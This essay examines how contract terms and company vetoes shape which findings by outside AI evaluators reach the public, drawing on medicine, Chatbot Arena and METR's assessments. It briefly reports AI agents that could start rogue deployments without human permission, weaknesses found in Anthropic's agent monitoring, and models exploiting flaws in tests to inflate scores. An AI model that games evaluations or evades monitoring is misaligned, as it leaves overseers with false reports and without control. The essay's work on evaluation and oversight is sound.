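On 12 October 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, ordered Tesla to provide information about these agreements. NHTSA wrote that it relied on consumers' reports to find safety defects. It called any agreement that might prevent or discourage drivers from reporting safety concerns to it "unacceptable". It added that limits on what drivers could share publicly made it harder for the agency to get relevant information.

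NHTSA thought that an NDA could be harmful even if it still allowed reports to the authorities. That view is useful to AI testers because companies often say such NDAs do little harm. Investigators can learn from a public video that a driver never thought to send them, and one driver's post may prompt others to report the same fault.

Tesla reportedly stopped requiring the NDA around the same time, but the agency's order may not have been the reason. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had already said publicly that the company probably did not need the agreement. NHTSA also had unusual leverage over Tesla because it can investigate defects and order recalls. US law has no comparable system of defect reports and recalls for general-purpose chatbots.

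### Laws written for AI

The EU AI Act gives outside evaluators no general right to publish their findings. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, including by trying to make them fail, and lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out its own evaluations. But it does not void contract terms that stop other testers from publishing.

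Article 87 of the Act gives a narrower protection by applying the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches. The directive covers self-employed people and contractors as well as employees, so it could protect an individual whom an AI company hired to test a model. A contract cannot waive this protection. It also covers going public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities have not acted on a report or the danger is imminent. But the person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law, and a finding that 30 of 500 answers were dangerous does not in itself show a breach.

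California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer writes these summaries, and the Act does not give outside evaluators a right to publish or to reply to a summary they disagree with.

The California law voids some secrecy terms, but only for employees who work on critical safety risks. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger to authorities such as the attorney general. This protection does not cover METR or other outside organisations, so an invited tester with the same evidence would have to rely on the wording of the NDA.

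Members of Congress proposed several bills on frontier AI in 2026, but none had become law by early December. An outside evaluator in the United States therefore has to rely on older laws, general contract law or the company's permission.

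## How these terms could select which findings reach the public

Restrictions on testing and publishing can change what the public believes about AI systems as well as how much it knows. Restrictions that depend on a company's consent are unlikely to remove findings at random, because the company has little reason to refuse a flattering report. The public would then see fewer reports, and those reports probably wouldn't be a fair sample.

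### From an idea to a published finding

The medical team from the earlier example could lose all or part of its finding at several points:

1. The university reads a testing ban and refuses to approve the project, so nobody runs the test.
2. The team drops its 100 persuasive prompts because the terms forbid bypassing safeguards. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on informal discussions with other researchers, say that some may choose milder attacks, or test text rather than more provocative images, because they don't know how companies will react.
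3. The team switches to a model with downloadable weights. It can publish the result, but the result is about a different product from the one patients use.
4. The company closes the account before the team has finished.
5. The team finds 30 dangerous answers and keeps them to itself, or shows them only to a few colleagues. Longpre and colleagues describe this kind of private sharing, and say that it can delay disclosure of the most sensitive findings.
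6. The company removes the transcripts from the draft, or delays its approval until it has released a new version.
7. The team publishes but does not name the chatbot, much as database researchers wrote "DBMS-X".

Some of these changes can do good, since a company may correct a mistake in the draft or use the delay to fix the flaw. But readers usually can't tell that anything changed. A paper about a downloadable model, for example, is unlikely to mention the chatbot that its authors decided not to test.

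Small losses also compound. If a fifth of critical findings disappeared at each of four stages, only about 41% would reach the public.

### Which findings are most exposed

A tester who compares rival products may need every company's permission to publish the comparison. If it covers five chatbots and each company independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the tester has only a 33% chance of being able to publish it in full. In practice, the companies' decisions would depend on the results, and the company in last place would have the most reason to refuse. Readers could then see scores for four chatbots with no sign that the worst one was left out.

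In a similar case in medicine, Boots Pharmaceutical tried to prevent publication of research showing that Synthroid, its brand-name thyroid drug, was no more effective than generic versions, according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*.

A contract may forbid both testing for security flaws and reporting them. Companies also have good reasons to delay some security reports, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular delay protects users or the company's reputation.

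Findings about non-public models are probably the easiest to suppress. Any other customer can repeat a suppressed test of a public chatbot, but few people have access to a non-public model, so a single refusal of permission to publish may keep the finding from the public entirely.

The company may not need to refuse publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outside assessors depend on good relations with developers for access to future models, and so may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could put that access at risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also points out that if reviews happen only when a developer agrees to them, the developer may be more willing to agree at times when it expects a favourable result.

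An ordinary error rate for a popular chatbot is much harder to suppress because so many people have an account and can measure it themselves.

### A worked example

This hypothetical example assumes that 30% of 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw. Testers examine every system and find every flaw. They publish 40% of the reports that describe a flaw and 90% of the clean reports.

| | Flawed systems | Clean systems | Share with a flaw |
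|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Report published | 120 | 630 | 16% |
| No report published | 180 | 70 | 72% |

Every published report is accurate, so someone choosing between two systems with reports has good information. But a reader who judged AI systems in general by these reports would think that 16% have a serious flaw, about half the true figure. If testers examined a system and no report appeared, the chance that it has a serious flaw is 72%.

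This distortion comes from the difference between the two publication rates. If testers also published only 40% of the clean reports, there would be 120 reports of flaws and 280 clean ones, and the share with a flaw would be the true 30%. A ban with no exceptions, if everyone obeyed it, would suppress both kinds of report equally, so it would leave readers uninformed but would not mislead them. A ban that allows publication with the company's consent lets more information through, but the company can choose which. The exception may still be better for the public, since a complete ban would also suppress the 120 reports of flaws.

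Now suppose that testers examine only a fifth of the systems, chosen at random, and that readers know this but don't know which ones. Testers examine 200 systems and publish nothing about 50 of them, 36 of which have a flaw. They don't test the other 800, 240 of which have a flaw. Readers can't tell the 50 unreported systems from the 800 untested ones. Of these 850 systems, 276 have a flaw, so a system with no published findings has a 32% chance of being flawed, barely above the starting rate of 30%.

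The silence would be stronger evidence of a flaw if testing were more common. With the same publication rates, the chance that a system with no published findings has a flaw would be 38% if testers examined half of all systems and 51% if they examined four-fifths.

A company with a bad result therefore gains a lot by keeping the test itself secret. A missing report is a strong warning if people know about the test, but otherwise the company's product looks like any of the 800 systems that nobody tested. A silent exit, which METR's pilot allowed, keeps both the finding and this warning from the public.

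Assuming that testers choose systems at random probably understates the chance that a system with no published findings has a flaw. If companies avoid tests they expect to fail, more than 30% of the untested systems will have a flaw.

Announcing that a test took place helps only if readers interpret the announcement correctly. Charnock and colleagues worry that stating only that a review occurred could create a false sense of security. In the example, 72% of the systems with a known test and no report have a flaw, so a reader who took the announcement as a seal of approval would usually be wrong.

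### Should buyers treat silence as bad news?

A well-known argument in economics implies that a company can't gain much by hiding a bad result, because buyers will assume the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a version of it in 1981.

Suppose four companies have products with safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each company knows its own score. If none of them publishes, buyers assume that every product scores the average, 50. The companies with 80 and 60 therefore publish, because their scores are higher than that. Buyers now know that the other two products average 30, so the company with 40 publishes too. Only the company with 20 stays silent, and buyers can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling.

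If unravelling worked perfectly for AI, publication bans would do little harm. A company with a decent result would give its consent, and buyers would avoid the others. But the argument depends on several premises, and some of them are doubtful here:

1. **The company knows the result.** This usually holds for invited testers, who send the company a draft. It often fails for ordinary customers. A bank that finds that Devin does poorly on its code has no duty to tell Cognition.
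2. **Buyers know that the company has a result.** This is the premise that fails most clearly, because so many tests take place in private. The absence of an outside score doesn't look suspicious either. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected public results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark had a score from only one party.
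3. **Buyers can check a published result.** Otherwise a company with a score of 20 could simply claim 80. Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.
4. **Publishing is free.** A company may have a good result that it can't publish without revealing a trade secret or helping attackers. If buyers know that this happens, they can't be sure that silence means a bad result.
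5. **Buyers agree on what a good result is.** They probably agree about dangerous medical advice. They may disagree about a chatbot that often declines to answer, which some will find safer and others useless.
6. **Buyers notice the silence and draw the right conclusion.** A hospital's purchasing department might. A patient who opens a chatbot at midnight is unlikely to wonder why nobody has published a test of it.

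Evidence from the database industry suggests that unravelling can fail even when everyone knows about the benchmark. Most popular cloud databases had no audited TPC-DS score in 2021, and customers evidently kept buying them anyway. Some vendors with good products may have decided that an audit wasn't worth the effort.

The argument is strongest for a standard test that buyers expect every company to report. If a developer has published results on the same safety test for each of its last five models but not for the sixth, buyers have good reason to ask why.

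### Sponsors' rights in clinical trials

Medicine offers better data on publication rights than AI does. Drug companies often pay academic doctors to run trials, and the agreements may let the company review the results or block their publication. Ethics committees keep each trial's protocol, or plan, where researchers can look up what rights the company had.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined 44 protocols from 1994–95 for company-initiated trials in Denmark. In 22 protocols, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints on publication. None of the published reports mentioned these constraints. The researchers found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004.

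This shows that such rights were common and that readers didn't know about them, but it can't show that companies used them to suppress results. According to a blog summary, *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), the older sample contained only trials that had led to a publication. It therefore could not have included any trial that a sponsor had kept from being published.

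Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* by starting from trial protocols, whether or not the trials had been published. They took 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003, and searched for resulting journal articles up to April 2013. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company a right to reject a manuscript or at least review it. Only 39 had no constraints, and the rest referred to separate documents.

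| Agreement in the protocol | Trials | Trials with a journal article | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company may reject or at least review | 393 | 240 | 61% |
| No constraints | 39 | 28 | 72% |

The gap is in the direction one would expect if companies were blocking results, but it is weak evidence that they were. Kasenda and colleagues did not test whether it was statistically significant, and with only 39 trials in the smaller group, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Among other differences between the groups, academic investigators sponsored 25 of the 39 unconstrained trials but only 10 of the 393 others.

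The effect could also be larger than this comparison shows, because the wording of many protocols was so ambiguous that the researchers had to combine vetoes with mere rights to review. If only vetoes stop publication, combining the two would make vetoes look less harmful. The researchers didn't ask investigators whether companies had used their rights, and say they can't estimate the effect on publication.

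Their evidence on secrecy is stronger. Of the 240 articles from trials in which the company had such a right, 177 did not mention an agreement, and another 18 suggested there were no constraints.

The practice continued in later trials. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, studied 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Investigators faced publication constraints in 30 of them. The sponsor could delay publication in 21, and investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments in 13. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples.

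*Industry-University Collaborations* describes a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, 20% of whom had delayed a publication by more than six months. Of those, 28% did so to slow the spread of undesired results, or just under 6% of everyone surveyed. This figure includes both scientists who chose to delay and those whose sponsor imposed the delay.

Many results would remain unpublished even without contractual limits. *Reporting bias in medical research* cites a follow-up of 124 unpublished studies, only 6 of which journals had rejected. In surveys, researchers with unpublished papers most often said that they had not submitted them because the results were negative or because they lacked interest, time or other resources. An AI researcher who finds nothing wrong with a chatbot may also decide that the paper isn't worth writing. That would skew the published findings toward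 flaws, which is the opposite effect of a company's veto.

These trials resemble the work of invited AI testers more than that of ordinary customers. A drug company often designs the trial, pays for it and has its own employees among the authors, whereas a customer who buys access to a chatbot designs and pays for the test alone. An ethics committee also has a record of each trial before it starts, so researchers can later discover that its results are missing, but most AI evaluations have no such public record.

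### A leaderboard that let companies choose their scores

The best measurements of selective release in AI come from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site had an unannounced policy of letting some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. In contests collected from the site between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

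Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if the models are equally good. Each score contains some random error because it depends on which visitors voted, and the highest score is likely to be one that this error raised. For example, if the typical error is 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they tested the site themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model without disclosing that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These are only two pairs, and each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more. But the effect depends on such errors, because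 a company allowed to choose between two scores can keep the one that is higher by chance.

The researchers also simulated testing more versions, and the best score rose with the number tested. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the organisers that its models rarely appeared. This is a reason to read the paper's criticism of competitors with some care, but it doesn't affect the mathematical argument about picking the best score.

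Chatbot Arena let companies withhold scores they didn't like for models they had submitted themselves, whereas a publication ban can contractually stop an outside tester from reporting a flaw. In both cases, the company chooses which results are published, and readers may not know about the ones it rejected. If readers had known that Meta's score was the best of 27, they could have discounted it.

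### Direct evidence from AI evaluations

Nobody appears to have measured how many findings about AI systems have been suppressed by contract terms. Researchers' accounts, such as those Longpre and colleagues collected, suggest that it happens. Stanford HAI says that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for better protection.

These accounts don't show how large the effect is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they heard from people who had chosen to do safety research, not from those who had stayed away. Their sample therefore misses the researchers the terms affected most, but it may also over-represent people with a bad experience to report, so the bias could go either way.

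There is better evidence that companies are selective about their own results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. It scored each from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a full account) on how much detail it gave about seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

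Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, but counted a developer's report even if it left the subject out. That difference doesn't explain as easily why developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although they had shown that they could report it.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", so they reported nothing. Another said that the company downplayed bias in the current political climate. Both were describing what companies say about their own models. A company with a veto over somebody else's report would probably have similar preferences, but the researchers did not ask about that.

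Readers of outside evaluations often can't tell whether the company had a veto. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed 20 AI evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 3 gave details of how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contractual arrangements. METR's notes on OpenAI's approval rights are therefore unusually open. Kasenda and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical journals.

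### Critical findings that do get published

Much criticism of restricted AI products is public, which counts against the view that these terms silence researchers. Longpre and colleagues list more than a dozen papers on jailbreaks and other attacks, and say that the terms of popular systems prohibited much of this work. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Of the 248 later sources that Reuel and colleagues collected, 211 came entirely from third parties. Ghosh and colleagues found that developers alone produced 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of those on benchmarks of AI agents.

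This is good evidence that the terms don't completely block most kinds of criticism, but weaker evidence that they suppress little of it. In the worked example, testers withheld 60% of their 300 reports of flaws. The public still saw 120, and someone reading those would hardly suspect that another 180 existed.

Published criticism is also uneven. Outsiders mostly study well-known models from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, according to Reuel and colleagues. They can study bias or harmful answers through an ordinary account, but need the company's help to learn about its energy use or the people who label its data. A large number of papers on jailbreaking ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of how many findings on non-public models are missing.

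Restricted access can also produce findings that would not otherwise exist. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's view that some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have found them, even under generous terms.

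The effect of a veto on what the public learns depends on what the company would have done without one. If it would have given the same access anyway, the veto can only reduce what the public learns, but if it would have refused, even a heavily restricted test may add something. Suppose a company allows 100 tests it would otherwise have refused, on condition that it can veto the reports. At the rates in the worked example, the public would get 12 reports of flaws and 63 clean reports. It would not hear about the other 18 flaws, but the company would know about them and could fix them.

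## Terms that protect secrets without giving the company a veto

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR confidential information for the report but had no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

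### How the pilot worked

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. The report then went through four steps:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
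2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote the public report, which also drew on public sources and its own tests of released models.
4. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a notice, not as a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

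An approval clause like OpenAI's gives a company control over both its secrets and the tester's conclusions. In the pilot, a company could withhold a figure, such as how often its monitoring missed a misbehaving agent, but could not block the overall finding. That finding was uncomfortable for all four companies. METR concluded that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

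The companies also had less to gain from stalling than they would have before a product launch, because METR assessed whole companies rather than a particular model and designed the exercise so it could be repeated at regular intervals.

### What the companies could still keep out

METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The most serious problem it listed is that, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason without the public hearing about it. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading a damning private report, the published version could look the same. Such a silent exit is weaker than a veto because the report on the other companies still appears, but it works just as well for a company that only wants to hide its own results.

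Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, partly to keep good working relationships with the companies.

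The same concern affected what METR wrote. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. A careful editor might have cut those anyway. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which was probably a greater loss for readers. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first would want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

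No publication clause can fully solve this problem, because even with an unlimited right to publish, METR could still have worried about whether the companies would invite it back.

### Replacing approval with notice and redaction

A notice period mainly prevents a company from delaying or blocking a report by not responding. If the company does nothing, the report can be published when the period ends, whereas an approval clause with no deadline would leave it unpublished. The company therefore has to review drafts quickly. A week may be too short to review a long technical report, and it is certainly too short to fix many security flaws. All four companies in the pilot accepted a one-week period, though they had already had a chance to remove their secrets.

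Limiting redactions to listed categories prevents a company from cutting a passage because it is embarrassing. But the company has to predict what will need protection, and a secret that fits none of the categories could become public. Anthropic accepted such a list for METR's embedded team, but not for METR's separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

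For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to its statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. A list of permitted redactions that included this category would restrict very little. Almost any fact about how a company speeds up its research could help a rival, so the categories need to be narrow as well as written down.

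A right to disclose redactions keeps readers from mistaking an incomplete report for a complete one. METR had this right in the Anthropic assessment and used it to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Disclosing redactions does a company little harm beyond some embarrassment, although METR found a few redactions hard to describe without revealing the hidden information. Wijk and colleagues used the same kind of statement in their investigation at OpenAI.

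Disclosure has limits too. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders could not interpret it for themselves, so the public, according to the statement, had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

It helps if the outside reviewer can see what the company has removed. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read a version that included five passages missing from the public one, so someone outside the company checked material that readers couldn't. METR also tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

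### One approval clause, rewritten

Under the approval clause in OpenAI's published supplier terms, a supplier may publish only if OpenAI agrees in writing. OpenAI can refuse for any reason and doesn't have to answer by any particular date.

A clause that protects the same secrets without a veto might look like this:

> You will send us your draft 20 working days before you publish. We may mark passages that reveal a trade secret, someone's personal data or working instructions for an attack, and we must tell you which of these each passage reveals. You will remove that material, but you may tell readers that you removed something and whether it mattered to your conclusions. We may suggest other changes, and you decide whether to make them. If we need time to fix a flaw, we may delay publication once, by up to 60 days. If you tested an unannounced product, you will wait to publish until we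 release it or six months pass, whichever is sooner. Apart from these delays, you may publish if we don't answer within the 20 working days. We cannot remove your overall conclusions, your failure rates or the fact that you did the test, but we may publish a reply.

Suppose the medical team from the earlier example submits its draft report on a released chatbot under this clause. The draft reports 30 dangerous answers out of 500, prints the 30 transcripts and calls the result "alarming". An appendix contains the persuasive prompts that worked best.

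The company could remove the prompts if they amounted to instructions for an attack. It could ask the team to drop the word "alarming" but could not insist. The transcripts would stay unless they contained personal data or exposed a trade secret, such as the hidden instructions that the company gives its chatbot. If the company never replied, the team could publish after 20 working days, whereas under the original clause it would have had to keep waiting.

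The two sides could disagree about whether something is a trade secret. In this draft, the company decides, and the team can only tell readers that it removed a passage and whether the passage mattered. Having a neutral lawyer decide would protect the team better but take more time and money. Without the ban on removing failure rates, the company could call the main finding a trade secret and have it removed.

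A sixty-day limit may be too short for a flaw in biological safeguards. A longer limit for a few named dangers would be reasonable, but an open-ended delay would give the company a veto again.

### Making missing reports visible

A public register would reveal tests that end without a published report. Before a test began, the tester would record who was testing which system and what questions the test was meant to answer. If no report followed, readers who might otherwise not have known about the test could ask why.

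Since 2005, many leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. In AI, METR keeps a public list of its evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The list is useful, but it covers only finished reports, so readers can't tell which tests never led to one.

A register would burden companies more than most of the other changes would. An entry could reveal an unreleased model, although the tester could use a code name and fill in the details after the release. Companies could also no longer withdraw without the public knowing, and some might then refuse to take part. METR offered that option partly because it depends on good relations with companies, so a compulsory register might have left it with fewer than four participants.

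A weaker version would be to publish only how many companies began the evaluation and how many finished. If five began and four finished, readers would know that something was missing but not which company had left. They might guess, because so few companies build the most advanced models, but the company could still deny it.

A right of reply gives a company another way to correct mistakes, which makes a veto harder to justify, though it doesn't directly prevent suppression. A reply mostly takes staff time, but a convincing one may require the company to reveal data it would rather keep private.

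Companies can usually reply to a report without a contractual right to do so. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish responded to METR's November report the day it came out and, according to ETV Bharat, promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. A contractual right of reply would matter more if it required the tester to print the company's reply with the report, since readers of the report may never see a social media post.

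In another exchange, METR kept its original criticism visible. It had found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support a conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that covered the expected changes, with an appendix on the differences between them. If the two organisations had settled everything in private drafts, readers would have seen the better argument without learning that Anthropic had first relied on a weaker one.

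### Terms for ordinary customers

Most testers never sign a special agreement, so changes to NDAs would not help them. A company could instead let any customer publish results if they explain the test well enough for others to repeat it, as AWS and Databricks do for databases. The company then can't approve good results and refuse bad ones, but in return it gets the information it needs to find a tester's mistakes.

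OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) illustrates what such a condition might require for AI. It recommends that reports describe the model and its settings, the tools and safeguards, and the budget of time, attempts and tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes). It also recommends that they explain how the testers drew out the model's abilities and checked for misleading results.

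Two of the playbook's examples show how much this can matter. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. In a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Comparing two models' scores would therefore be very misleading if one had ten times the budget.

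However, a small team may not be able to supply everything on OpenAI's list. Customers often can't tell exactly which version of a hosted model answered them or which filters were running. If a contract made permission to publish depend on such details, the company could use any gap as a reason to object. The condition should cover only what the tester controls, and let the tester send dangerous prompts to the company privately instead of publishing them.

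A research exception to output restrictions would let a team release the model's responses and the trained judge used to score them, though rivals might use them for distillation. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 partly allowed this by letting people train and release other models using Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. This was easier for Meta to allow because it was already giving away the weights.

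Proposals for a safe harbour deal with the testing itself. In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would not suspend their accounts for the research. It could let trusted organisations such as universities vet researchers, or give those who lose access an independent appeal.

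The second promise is more useful to most academics but harder to keep. Someone looking for bomb-making instructions could pose as a researcher, and their prompts might look the same as a real researcher's. Having universities vet researchers would reduce this risk but leave out independent researchers and journalists.

A safe harbour for testing doesn't automatically allow publication. If Luma AI promised not to punish good-faith security tests but left its publication ban in place, a researcher could find a flaw without penalty and then breach the contract by reporting how often it occurred. The promise would need to cover both testing and publication.

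### What standards and codes promise

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, has the clearest commitment on publication. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models give independent evaluators free access to released models and promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing people's data and following the company's procedure for disclosing flaws.

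That procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. The code allows a longer delay only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase a serious risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta declined. A signatory that used an open-ended approval clause against one of these evaluators would have difficulty reconciling it with the code.

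The commitment covers only models already on the market, and only evaluators whom the company selects under its own published criteria, so the medical team would have to apply. For outside evaluations in general, the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

Industry guidance covers how to test in far more detail than who may publish. In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described how its members use outside assessors. The Forum expects assessors to follow confidentiality agreements and to receive "only the minimum information necessary". It values thorough reporting of results, but the report does not give assessors a right to publish them and leaves "protocols for sharing findings" to future work.

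OpenAI's playbook, published ten days after METR's Frontier Risk Report, makes its requests for detail "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". It does not specify who decides whether a concern is valid, so a company could follow all the playbook's recommendations and still keep a veto.

Government guidance favours more openness. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators maximise transparency by default and report enough for others to judge the quality of an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. Canada also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, which the AI Security Institute (2026) says is meant to support third-party evaluators.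 The network (2026) calls these evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

Guidance for evaluators can't release them from a contract. An evaluator who wants to follow the Canadian default but has signed OpenAI's supplier terms still needs OpenAI's approval to publish. The guidance is most useful before signing, when the evaluator can cite it as a reason to change the wording.

Some proposals for auditing AI developers rely less on public detail and more on auditors with deep, secure access, who tell everyone else how far to trust the company's claims. This is because many facts about safety and security are, on this view, legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. The proposed levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. This approach could justify heavy redaction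 of evidence, but it makes a company veto over conclusions even more harmful, because the conclusion may be all that the public gets.

At a Stanford workshop on third-party evaluation, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports her argument that this can bias evaluations and limit information sharing. A company that lets outsiders evaluate its systems but decides which results to publish has only partly met her objection.

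### Would companies grant less access?

The main argument for keeping a veto is that without one, companies will show testers less. OpenAI's behaviour gives this some support. In May 2026 it accepted a report that it had no right to approve, but in June it again required approval, this time for METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI had provided the final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and updated answers to the questionnaire from the pilot. OpenAI may have wanted more control because the June post was about a single new product, while the May report covered four companies.

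Companies can also limit the questions that testers investigate. Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face hack focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers. However, OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

Companies have reason to be careful about giving evaluators access, whether or not the evaluators publish a report. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Better security would address this risk, but a veto over publication would not.

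The pilot is the best evidence against the objection. METR thanked the four companies for giving it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its previous outside evaluations. In a later progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the depth of access let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Its access and its freedom to publish have both grown since early 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude under an earlier name and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

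Companies have also kept working with METR after critical reports. METR rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026. By early November, METR had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and reviewed two sections of the company's next risk report. OpenAI let METR's staff onto its premises and then invited METR to attack its monitoring system, both within four months of the post describing GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

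This evidence probably makes the objection look weaker than it is. Companies could leave the pilot silently, so outsiders can't tell whether any left over its terms. METR is also in an unusually strong position to turn down a bad contract, because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A small university group that asked OpenAI for the same terms might not be invited at all.

A tester who can't get acceptable terms can still test public models. METR lists 15 evaluation reports, and three of them, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. But testing public models is a poor substitute for questions about unreleased models or a company's internal safeguards.

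Regulators could avoid the bargain by making access compulsory. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed in April would make clear that this includes the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and every level of access the company gives its own employees. A company could not then offer the Commission less access in return for a right to publish. But only the Commission and the experts it appoints have this power, so METR and the medical team would still have to negotiate unless the Commission appointed them.
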